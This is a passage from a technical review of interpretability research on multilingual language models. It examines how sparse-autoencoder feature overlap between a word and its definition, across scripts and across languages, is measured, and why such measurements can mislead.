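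Both alternatives can mislead. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to turn any middle state, including an English one, into the final non-English prediction, which could hide a real intermediate step in English. The statistical model is trained on the states of texts in known languages, so it may detect traces of the input language that play no part in choosing the next word. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which method best reflects the language model's computation.

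The two sides partly agree. Wendler and colleagues accept that the concepts are biased towards English, and Schut and colleagues describe a space "closest to English" rather than literal translation. They still disagree about whether the model's middle layers keep distinctions that English doesn't make.

### Words without a good equivalent

Translating "fleur" into Chinese cannot show whether the shared space is English, because an English label and a neutral concept would lead to the same Chinese word. A better test is a word such as German "Schadenfreude" (joy at another's misfortune) or Japanese "komorebi" (sunlight filtering through trees). A model that represented each word by its nearest English equivalent would lose part of the meaning. A neutral space could keep it, though the lens would still show only the nearest available tokens.

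Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, tested Korean and English adjectives for emotions, including 19 Korean and 27 English words with no single-word equivalent in the other language. They used models trained on just these two languages and placed each word in the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent. They then measured how similar each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language, correcting for words that are close to many others.

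Different combinations of model, layer, vector transformation and random data split gave 4,000 sets of vectors for each language. The words without an equivalent tended to be further from their nearest neighbour than the words with one in 94% of the sets for Korean and 97% of those for English. Classifiers based on these similarities ranked a random word without an equivalent above a random word with one 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. They flagged 18 of the 19 Korean words without an equivalent and 26 of the 27 English ones, but also flagged some words that have equivalents.

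These models therefore do not simply give a word without an equivalent the same vector as the closest word in the other language. Rarity may explain part of the difference, if words without an equivalent are also less common. The result also provides little evidence about an English pivot, because the models were bilingual and the researchers used the first layer, the last layers and sentence embeddings rather than the middle layers. Gong's third list is a less specific test, since it mixes untranslatable words with ambiguous words and false friends. LaBSE's score fell from 0.81 on the first list to 0.58 on the third.

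Jung and colleagues compared words only with other single words. A definition phrase such as "joy at another's misfortune" may be closer to "Schadenfreude" than any single English word is. Researchers could compare the two in the middle layers of an English-dominated model, with a phrase such as "sorrow at another's misfortune" as the baseline. This would test whether the model keeps a meaning that English has no word for, and whether it represents a definition phrase similarly to the word it defines.

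## Measuring the overlap of features, and how the measurement goes wrong

Cosine similarity compares two hidden states with a single number, which doesn't show what they have in common. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks each state into features, so researchers can list the features active for both "woman" and "adult female human" and those active for only one. Counts of these features depend on the SAE as well as the language model. Researchers have tested how reliable the counts are on reworded sentences, similar passages and the same words in new contexts, but not on a word and a phrase that defines it.

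### From a hidden state to an active set

An SAE has an encoder, which gives every feature in its dictionary a score, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from the features that score high enough. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the standard equations. For a hidden state *h*,

*a* = *σ*(*W*(enc)*h* + *b*(enc)),

*ĥ* = *W*(dec)*a* + *b*(dec).

Each row of *W*(enc) holds the weights for one feature's score. The function *σ* sets most of the scores to zero, and the list *a* contains the results. Each column of *W*(dec) is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*. Training brings *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping most entries of *a* at zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than the hidden state has numbers. For example, GPT-2's hidden states have 768 numbers, and an SAE for GPT-2 may have 12,288 features.

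The active set consists of the features whose entry in *a* is above zero, and SAEs differ in how *σ* selects them. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* highest scores, except any that are negative, and sets the rest to zero. A threshold SAE, usually a type called JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps every feature whose score exceeds its threshold.

Suppose five features score 9, 6, 3.1, 3.0 and 0.5. A TopK SAE with *k* = 3 keeps the first three, and a threshold SAE with all thresholds at 2 keeps the first four. If a rewording lowers the 3.1 to 2.9, the TopK SAE replaces that feature with the one scoring 3.0, while the threshold SAE keeps the same four. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active therefore depends partly on the scores of other features.

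### Jaccard overlap and retention

Let *A* be the active set for one expression and *B* the active set for another. The most common measure of their similarity is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Retention is the share of the first expression's features that are also active for the second, or |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|.

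Suppose that 50 features are active for "woman", 60 for "adult female human" and 22 for both. Then 50 + 60 − 22 = 88 features are active for at least one, so the Jaccard overlap is 22/88 = 0.25. Retention is 22/50 = 0.44 as a share of the word's features, and 22/60, or about 0.37, as a share of the phrase's. Even if the phrase activated all 50 features of "woman", the Jaccard overlap would be only 50/60, or about 0.83, because the phrase has ten more. If both sets were the same size and shared half their features, retention would be 0.5 and the Jaccard overlap one third.

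Both measures also ignore how strongly a feature is active, so one that barely passes the threshold counts as much as the strongest.

### The choice of token

"Woman" is usually a single token, but the phrase has at least three, and the measured overlap depends on how researchers combine the features of those tokens. The table continues the example with invented numbers, and "woman" has 50 active features throughout.

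| State used for the phrase | Active features | Shared with "woman" | Jaccard overlap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At "human" | 60 | 22 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| At "female" | 55 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Average over the three tokens | 40 | 18 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Features active at any of the three | 150 | 33 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Counting features from any token raises retention, because the larger set contains more of the features of "woman", but lowers the Jaccard overlap, because it also adds many other features. Averaging the hidden states can remove features. A feature's score for an averaged state is the average of its scores for the separate states, so a feature that scores 9 at "female" and 0 at the other two tokens scores 3 for the averaged state. With a threshold of 4, the feature is active at "female" but not in the averaged state.

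*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared three such choices for whole sentences in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Taking the maximum over tokens gave overlaps close to 1, and taking the mean gave results that varied erratically between layers. Only the last token clearly separated the sentences of interest from the baseline.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a model's hidden states are very similar to those it produces for the last token alone. Many features at the end of a short phrase such as "adult female human" may therefore reflect only the word "human".

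### Similar states with different active sets

An SAE always activates the same set of features for identical hidden states, so a low overlap means the states differ. But the difference may be small, because the SAE can use separate features for very similar content.

One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens beginning with a capital "L". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two features, one active on "they" and the other on "he/she", whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.759. The two were never active together in the test data. In an overlap count, such a pair scores the same as two unrelated features. When Karne used a dictionary 16 times as large, all the overlaps fell, although the language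 model and the sentences were the same.

Absorption is harder to notice. In this case, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. Let *u* be a direction for the meaning that "woman" and its definition share, and *v* a direction for whatever is peculiar to the word "woman". Suppose that both have length 1, that they are at right angles and that *v* occurs only together with *u*. The state for the phrase is *u* and the state for the word is *u* + *v*, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both states perfectly:

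| Features in the dictionary | Active for the phrase | Active for the word | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* and *v* | *u* | *u* and *v* | 0.5 |
| *u* and *u* + *v* | *u* | *u* + *v* | 0 |

The second dictionary needs only one active feature for "woman" instead of two, and training rewards SAEs for activating few features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a simple case in which absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. This result does not prove that training always ends in absorption.

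Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. In one for Gemma-2-2B, a feature was active on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Switching off the specific feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature. The experiment was about spelling, but the same incentive exists wherever one property implies another. For example, being a woman implies being a person.

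Some SAE features encode a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined these features and found that, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of them were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. If an SAE has a single-token feature for "woman", a phrase that defines the word can't activate it.

### Features that fail on similar text

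Sensitivity applies the idea of retention to one feature across many texts. It is the probability that a feature active on one text is also active on another with similar content. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked for new passages with the same properties, and counted how many of these activated the feature.

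In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the passages did not cause most of these failures. Human raters found 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

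Only about 6% of the interpretable features did this badly, but the test was lenient. New passages for a feature about watermelons, for example, could use the word "watermelon" again, whereas a definition phrase avoids the word it defines. Tian and colleagues also left out features that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which excluded 79% of the features in the widest SAEs. Among the remaining features, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. A wider SAE can therefore give a lower overlap even if the language model represents the texts in the same way as before.

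### The cutoff in TopK autoencoders

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*, and tested whether features active on a passage stayed active on actual paraphrases of it. The losses were concentrated in what they call rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of states.

| *k* | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
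|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In a near-tie, the scores just above and just below the cutoff differ by less than 0.01. Dictionary size changed average sensitivity by less than two percentage points. Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so an SAE that fits the hidden states better can be less stable under paraphrase.

The explanation Huang and colleagues offer is that a larger *k* moves the cutoff into a part of the ranking where many features have almost the same score. A small shift in the hidden state can then reorder them. In one example, a feature in 128th place, the last one selected, fell to 155th when "transcends language" became "surpasses language barriers". (Some features selected this close to the cutoff have negative scores and never count as active, so the example illustrates the reordering rather than a measured loss.)

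To test this account, they sorted active features into eight groups by how far each one's score exceeded the cutoff. Paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the features in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those in the farthest. A threshold SAE for Gemma-2-9B showed the same trend, losing 61.8% of the features nearest its threshold and 1.5% of those farthest from it.

A feature's distance from the cutoff clearly matters, but near-ties probably don't explain the whole loss. If paraphrasing raised scores as often as it lowered them, only about half of the features right at the cutoff should drop out. Instead, 94% did, so their scores usually fell, perhaps because some of them respond to the original wording.

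Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend in *k*. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity. The two groups sampled features differently, which may account for the disagreement. Tian and colleagues started mostly from passages that activate a feature strongly, so the feature's score was probably well above the cutoff, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every feature that was active at all. The rare group also changes with *k*, because in a dictionary of 12,288 features, the average feature can be active on at most 0.26% of states when *k* is 32 and 1.04% when *k* is 128. Huang and colleagues also measured sensitivity on states averaged over a whole passage, although the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the states of single tokens. The effect of *k* on an overlap measured at the last token is therefore uncertain.

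### Training features to survive a paraphrase

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by adding a term to the training loss. Let *x* be a passage and *x′* its paraphrase, and let *sᵢ*(*x′*) be the score of feature *i* on the paraphrase. Let *B*(*x′*) be a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff there. For the features active on *x*, the extra term is

*λ* · mean of max(0, *γ* − (*sᵢ*(*x′*) − *B*(*x′*))).

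It is zero once each of these features exceeds its closest competitors on the paraphrase by at least *γ*, where *γ* is 0.01. On 1,712 pairs of texts not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 percentage points in a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff worked much worse, quadrupling the reconstruction error and lowering sensitivity.

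A control in the same study makes the repair look less useful for comparing meanings. With the new training term, retention of rare features rose from 0.690 to 0.755 on true paraphrases, but it also rose from 0.452 to 0.507 on paraphrases of other passages. The difference between the two grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. Most of the gain therefore came from features staying active more often, whether or not the second text meant the same as the first.

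### Different autoencoders for the same model

The active set also depends on the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set those weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. The shared fraction fell as dictionary size and *k* increased, and was lower for TopK SAEs than for an older type with a different sparsity penalty.

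*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared features by when they were active rather than by their directions. In two SAEs that differed only in seed, 68% of the features in one had a Jaccard overlap below 0.1 with every feature in the other, though rare features can easily fall below 0.1 by chance.

A feature that "woman" and its definition share in one SAE may therefore have no equivalent in another. Different SAEs may divide up the same similarities in different ways, so the average overlap over many word–definition pairs could still be stable across SAEs, but neither study measured whether it is.

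### The effect of surrounding text

Even the same words can activate different features in a new context. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and recorded the active features at the last token of a phrase that all versions kept. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap with the original prompt's features across 27 SAEs for eight models. The examples are based on "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

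| Change | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | "The office window was closed before lunch." added in front | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | An unrelated note about bicycles, with an instruction to ignore it | 0.36 |
| Instruction added | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Format label | "Prompt:" added in front | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
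| Word swap | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 |

Replacing "Maya" with "Olivia" had the smallest effect, even though it changes what the sentence says. Adding a sentence about an office window removed more than half of the overlap without changing the request. In the small Pythia model, blocking attention to the added context reduced the strongest recurring feature changes to less than a tenth of their size, so these changes came mainly from information that attention carried over from that context.

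In the definition phrase "adult female human", the word "human" always follows "adult female", so its context differs from that of "woman". This difference may explain some of the missing overlap between the phrase and the word. As with cosine similarity, even two uses of "woman" in different sentences would probably score well below 1.

### Why unrelated texts share features

A high overlap can be just as misleading, because some features are active on much of all text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the two most frequent features in SAEs for GPT-2. One is active on about 40% of tokens, mostly late in a text, and the other on about 35%, mostly early. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found frequent features in Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the start of a sentence, the part of speech or how uncertain the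 next-word prediction is. When they removed the directions of these features from the hidden states and trained a new SAE, almost no frequent features appeared. The language model therefore seems to represent this information, but the information has little to do with whether two expressions mean the same thing.

In the earlier example, suppose that 15 of the 22 shared features are of this general kind. Leaving them out reduces the sets to 35 and 45 features, with 7 in common. The Jaccard overlap falls from 0.25 to 7/73, or about 0.10, and retention falls from 0.44 to 0.20.

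The overlap expected from random draws is therefore the wrong baseline. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) puts this random overlap at about 0.001 for two sets of 32 features. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found an average overlap of about 0.28 for real but unrelated sentences and 0.54 for paraphrases. If unrelated expressions also overlapped by 0.28 in the SAE used for "woman" and its definition, an overlap of 0.25 would not be evidence of shared meaning.

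### Controls for an overlap test

A sound test of "woman" against "adult female human" would put both into the same sentences and fix the reading position in advance. Its baseline should include "adult male human" as well as unrelated phrases. Some expressions share more features with everything, so the best comparison uses each of them on both sides:

[*J*(woman, adult female human) + *J*(man, adult male human)] − [*J*(woman, adult male human) + *J*(man, adult female human)].

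If the four overlaps are 0.25, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.20, in that order, the result is 0.11. A clearly positive average over many such sets of expressions would show that the shared features distinguish the right definition from a similar wrong one. The overlap between the same word in two different sentences would give a realistic upper limit.

Researchers should also repeat the count without features that are active on more than, say, 10% of tokens, or give rare features more weight. They should use several SAEs for the same layer, with different seeds, dictionary sizes and values of *k*, including both TopK and threshold types. For features that only one expression activates, they should report how far the scores were from the cutoff.

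Because of splitting and absorption, researchers need a check that doesn't count features. The decoder turns each set of active features back into a vector, so they can center these reconstructions and compare the cosine similarity of the two expressions with that of the mismatched pairs. If the reconstructions of "woman" and its definition are much closer than those of the mismatched pairs, but the feature overlap is no higher, the SAE has probably used different features for similar content. Researchers should run the same comparison on the original hidden states, since the reconstructions may leave out part of what the two expressions share.

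## What feature overlap shows across wordings, scripts and languages

Karne measured how much the active set in Gemma-3-27B changes when a sentence keeps its meaning but changes script, language or wording. The test used 300 FLORES sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can be changed on its own. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, reworded each English sentence and translated the result into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers checked the rewordings and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

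### Changing one property at a time

For each of the 62 layers, Karne recorded the features active at the last token of each text, using threshold SAEs with 16,384 features each. At layer 31, an average text had about 22 active features. The table gives the Jaccard overlap averaged over layers.

| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | Unrelated Serbian and Russian sentences, both in Cyrillic |
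| Wording | An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | Identical texts (1.0) |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | Unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script |
| Script, wording and language | An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | Unrelated English and Russian sentences (0.13) |

The last comparison is the best evidence about meaning, because the two texts have little else in common. If the sentences being compared have the same number of active features, an overlap of 0.39 means that the English sentence shares about 56% of its active features with the Russian paraphrase, compared with about 23% for an unrelated Russian sentence.

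The effects of these changes also varied with depth. The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases dipped in the first layer or two, peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. The overlap between Serbian and Russian declined through the second half of the network, while the overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high until a sharp drop near the output. A late drop fits the theory of next-token prediction, since texts in different scripts or languages continue with different tokens. Rewording within English had roughly the same effect at all depths, perhaps because much the same text can follow either version of a finished sentence.

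The 0.63 overlap for reworded text has no baseline from mismatched pairs. Karne compared it with the overlap of identical texts, reasoning that two texts with the same wording can't differ in meaning. The 0.63 therefore includes the overlap that any two English sentences would have.

The general pattern also appeared in smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Llama model, the overlap between scripts averaged 0.48, and the overlap between paraphrases ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 across layers. Rewording therefore can't have reduced overlap much more than changing the script did.

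### The same sentence in two alphabets

Karne measured a baseline for rewording in an earlier study of 30 sentences and five Gemma models. With 65,536-feature SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model, English paraphrases had an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for unrelated English sentences.

The study's main result is that changing the alphabet of a Serbian sentence altered the set of active features less than rewording it did. Averaged over all models, the overlap was 0.58 after a change of alphabet and 0.54 after rewording. This difference is small, but there is a strong trend with model size.

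| Parameters | Script changed | Reworded | Both changed | Unrelated, in different scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the script reduced feature overlap more than rewording did, and left it only slightly above the baseline. The two changes reduced overlap by about the same amount at 1 billion parameters, and rewording reduced it more in models with 4 billion or more. In the largest model, changing the script of a reworded sentence lowered the overlap only from 0.50 to 0.47.

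Karne argues that memorisation can't explain these results, because training text rarely contains a sentence in one script near its paraphrase in the other. That is plausible, but Serbian training text contains the same everyday words in both alphabets, so the model had many chances to learn that they correspond. The last token of a complete sentence is also usually a full stop, which is the same in both scripts, so the states Karne compared may have come from identical tokens, with only the preceding text in a different alphabet.

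### From sentences to a word and its definition

In the larger models, changing the wording reduced feature overlap more than changing the script did. "Woman" may therefore share fewer features with "adult female human" than with the same word written in another alphabet. Neither study compared a word with a definition phrase, though, and there are reasons to expect the overlap to differ from the figure for sentences.

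In the larger study, Claude had instructions to keep names, numbers and technical terms, so a sentence and its paraphrase often share tokens. "Woman" and its definition share none, which should lower their feature overlap. But both studies read the state at the end of the sentence, so if two sentences differed only in using "woman" or its definition, their shared context should raise the overlap.

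### Which features survive a rewording

Karne's larger study also followed individual features. It began with features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically generated labels described a topic, such as "musical instruments". The table shows how often, in percent, these features were inactive on other versions of the sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
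|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

On unrelated sentences, the same features were inactive in 77 to 96% of cases. Features that respond to a topic in two languages thus usually stay active when the English is reworded. But the selection makes the rewording figures higher than they would be for features in general. The Russian paraphrase is a translation of the English one, so a feature that depends on the original wording would probably have failed the first test.

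The two Serbian scripts gave nearly the same result at layer 16, but by layer 53 the features failed much more often on Cyrillic. Karne suggests this is because Serbian Cyrillic is rarer in training text. If rarity is the cause, an unusual phrase such as "adult female human" might also lose features in the deeper layers, even though each of its words is common.

A missing feature does not always mean that the model failed to represent the content. Karne inspected 60 failures by hand and found the labelled topic at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other cases, the feature had responded to something in the English and Russian versions that its label did not describe. A more general feature may also have replaced the missing one, but the study did not check this.

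### "The opposite of small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested single words by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese. To find features, they used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that reproduces what the MLP steps add to the hidden states, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect those in later layers.

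In all three languages, features for small size and features for oppositeness together activated features for largeness. Other features identified the language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and led the model to answer in that language. The researchers had grouped 27 features as the multilingual part of this process, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three, so a feature can be active in several languages but matter much less in some of them. The figure of 20 out of 27 is not comparable with a Jaccard overlap, because the researchers counted only features they had already identified as multilingual.

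Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part of the process at a time:

- Replacing the features for oppositeness with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
- Replacing the features for size with features for heat, taken from the English word "hot", made it give the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question.
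- Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer.

In the second experiment, features taken from an English word worked in place of those at "petit" and "小", so the later layers could use them in all three languages. This is stronger evidence of shared word meaning than overlap alone, but it concerns translation pairs. The prompts did not include a definition such as "of little size", so the experiment did not test whether a phrase activates the same size features.

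The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the original prompt, and they began to determine the answer in each language at about four times their normal strength. Such strengths don't occur in normal use, so the experiment shows what the model can do with these features more clearly than what it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are among the successes.

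Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that the middle layers form a shared multilingual space rather than an English one, with English as the default output. The features for largeness had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features.

### Longer texts and larger models

To test whether such sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they calculated the Jaccard overlap of the features active anywhere in the two texts, using unrelated paragraphs in the same languages as a baseline. The translations shared more features in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, which were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, especially between languages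 with different scripts. In a summary of the work, Anthropic reports that the proportion of features Haiku shares across languages is more than twice the smaller model's. But each model has its own feature dictionary, which may account for part of the difference.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) later noticed in *Circuits Updates* that this overlap increases with the length of the text. A longer text gives irrelevant features more chances to become active in both languages, which would raise the overlap regardless of what the texts mean. Alternatively, the model may represent the meaning better once it has processed more of the text.

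To distinguish these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then only the last sentences. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first in matching paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. Irrelevant features should have raised the overlap in both cases, so the results favour the second explanation. Jermyn and Gurnee present this as preliminary work.

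If the pattern extends to shorter texts, a word and its definition should be hardest to match when they appear alone, because true pairs would share relatively few features and unrelated pairs relatively many. This is another reason to put both into a sentence or paragraph.

### Models trained with and without English

Researchers can't vary the training data of a finished model such as Claude, so Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four models of about 178 million parameters on text that was 20, 50, 70 or 90% English, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained a fifth on equal amounts of those four languages, without English. All five used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language.

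The researchers scored each transcoder feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. Let *pₗ* be the share of the texts activating a feature that are in language *l*. The score for five languages, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

*H* = −Σₗ *pₗ* log *pₗ* / log 5.

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one whose activity is divided equally between two languages scores about 0.43, and one whose activity is divided equally among all five scores 1. With every mixture, the average score, weighted by how often each feature is active, was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The score peaked at layers 5 and 6 of 12 whether or not the mixture included English. Smaller models with four layers did not show the rise and fall.

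Multilingual features in the middle layers thus do not require a dominant language, or English in particular. But the score does not measure whether translations activate the same features. A feature that responds to commas or the start of a text could be active equally often in all five languages and score 1, regardless of what the texts mean.

Harrasse and colleagues traced how the models complete translated prompts. For seasons, days of the week and opposites, they found groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. Predictions of function words such as prepositions relied mostly on language-specific features. When the model whose training data was 90% English failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, a group of features for men and women was missing from its computation. The model answered correctly when they strengthened that group and weakened the features that led it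 to repeat "men".

The Arabic failure shows that a model can have a shared feature and still not activate it for every expression of the same meaning. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the tokenizer, which splits many Arabic words into meaningless fragments that the early layers must reassemble. "Adult female human" consists of whole English words, so this problem doesn't apply to it.

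### Why other counts look so different

Some measures of sharing between languages give much lower numbers because they count only the features most useful for a particular task. Suppose a researcher lists the 20 features that best identify toxic comments in English and does the same for Russian. If the lists have *m* features in common, their Jaccard overlap is *m*/(40 − *m*), which is about 0.05 for two shared features and 0.25 for eight. Such scores are compatible with Karne's 0.39, because a feature may be active in both languages but rank 15th in one and 25th in the other. The overlap may also be lower because the comments in the two languages use different kinds of insult or discuss different topics.

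The features can carry over between languages even if the rankings differ. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on SAE features to detect toxic comments in five languages. Classifiers worked best in their training language, but those trained on English lost only a moderate amount of accuracy in the others. The features they relied on must therefore have kept much of their usefulness in those languages.

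In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found that only 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B were specific to one of 15 languages. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in its language, and less than half as often in any other language. The remaining features are therefore not necessarily shared between languages. For example, a feature that responds only to one French word is specific to French but much too rare to qualify.

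Harrasse and colleagues report that 77 to 84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English. This is hard to interpret because they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those texts were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The percentages must measure something else, and they are not evidence of how much the languages share.

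### Whether the shared features do the work

A feature can be active for two expressions without affecting what the model does with either. Testing whether it has an effect requires changing it, as Lindsey and colleagues did. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested shared features that represent grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense.

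In one study, researchers compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, with Aya-23-8B, developed for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, they trained a linear probe on the states of the middle layer, then estimated which 32 SAE features most affected the probe's decision. The Jaccard overlap between the lists for different languages reached 50%, or about 21 shared features out of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

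The researchers then removed every feature in Llama 3 that was influential in at least two languages, which reduced the probes' accuracy to 61% on average. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so the probes depended heavily on a small group of widely shared features.

The method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers selected the features for their influence on the same probes. The probes are also separate classifiers, so they show what information the states contain but not whether the language model uses it. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed single features while Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Strengthening one feature often changed the tense, gender or number in the translation, and rarely changed other grammatical properties. For some properties, one feature was usually not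 enough. The researchers had to choose the strength by trial and error, and sometimes the output became nonsense.

The experiment shows that shared grammatical features can control what the model writes. It did not test word meaning, which may differ from grammar in this respect. A model gains a lot from having one feature for a plural marker, which applies to thousands of nouns, but it gains less from sharing a feature among the few expressions that refer to a particular kind of object.

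Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested directly whether features that recur across languages have the same effect in each. They looked for features that make a model begin translating. In Gemma 2, they searched four combinations of languages:

- English to Chinese, with English instructions
- Chinese to English, with Chinese instructions
- Chinese to Japanese, with Chinese instructions
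- Chinese to Japanese, with English instructions

The researchers found 22 features that passed their tests for consistent activity in all four. They then doubled each feature or switched it off at the last token of the prompt, for 862 new sentences. Doubling a feature that starts translation should improve the result, and switching it off should worsen it. Only one of the 22 had clear effects like these. Doubling it raised a standard quality score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and switching it off lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. It had the expected effects in all 23 combinations of languages and instructions that the researchers tried.

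Gemma 3 also had 22 recurring features, and again one stood out. Doubling that feature improved translation in 22 of the 23 combinations, though the gains were smaller and 18 were statistically significant.

Some of the other 21 features in each model also mattered. In Gemma 3, switching off one of them lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also made translations worse, so the model clearly depended on that feature, though not as a simple switch for translation. Six others had effects in the expected direction in all four original combinations, but switching them off lowered the score less. Changing features one at a time can also underestimate their importance, because another feature may supply the same information.

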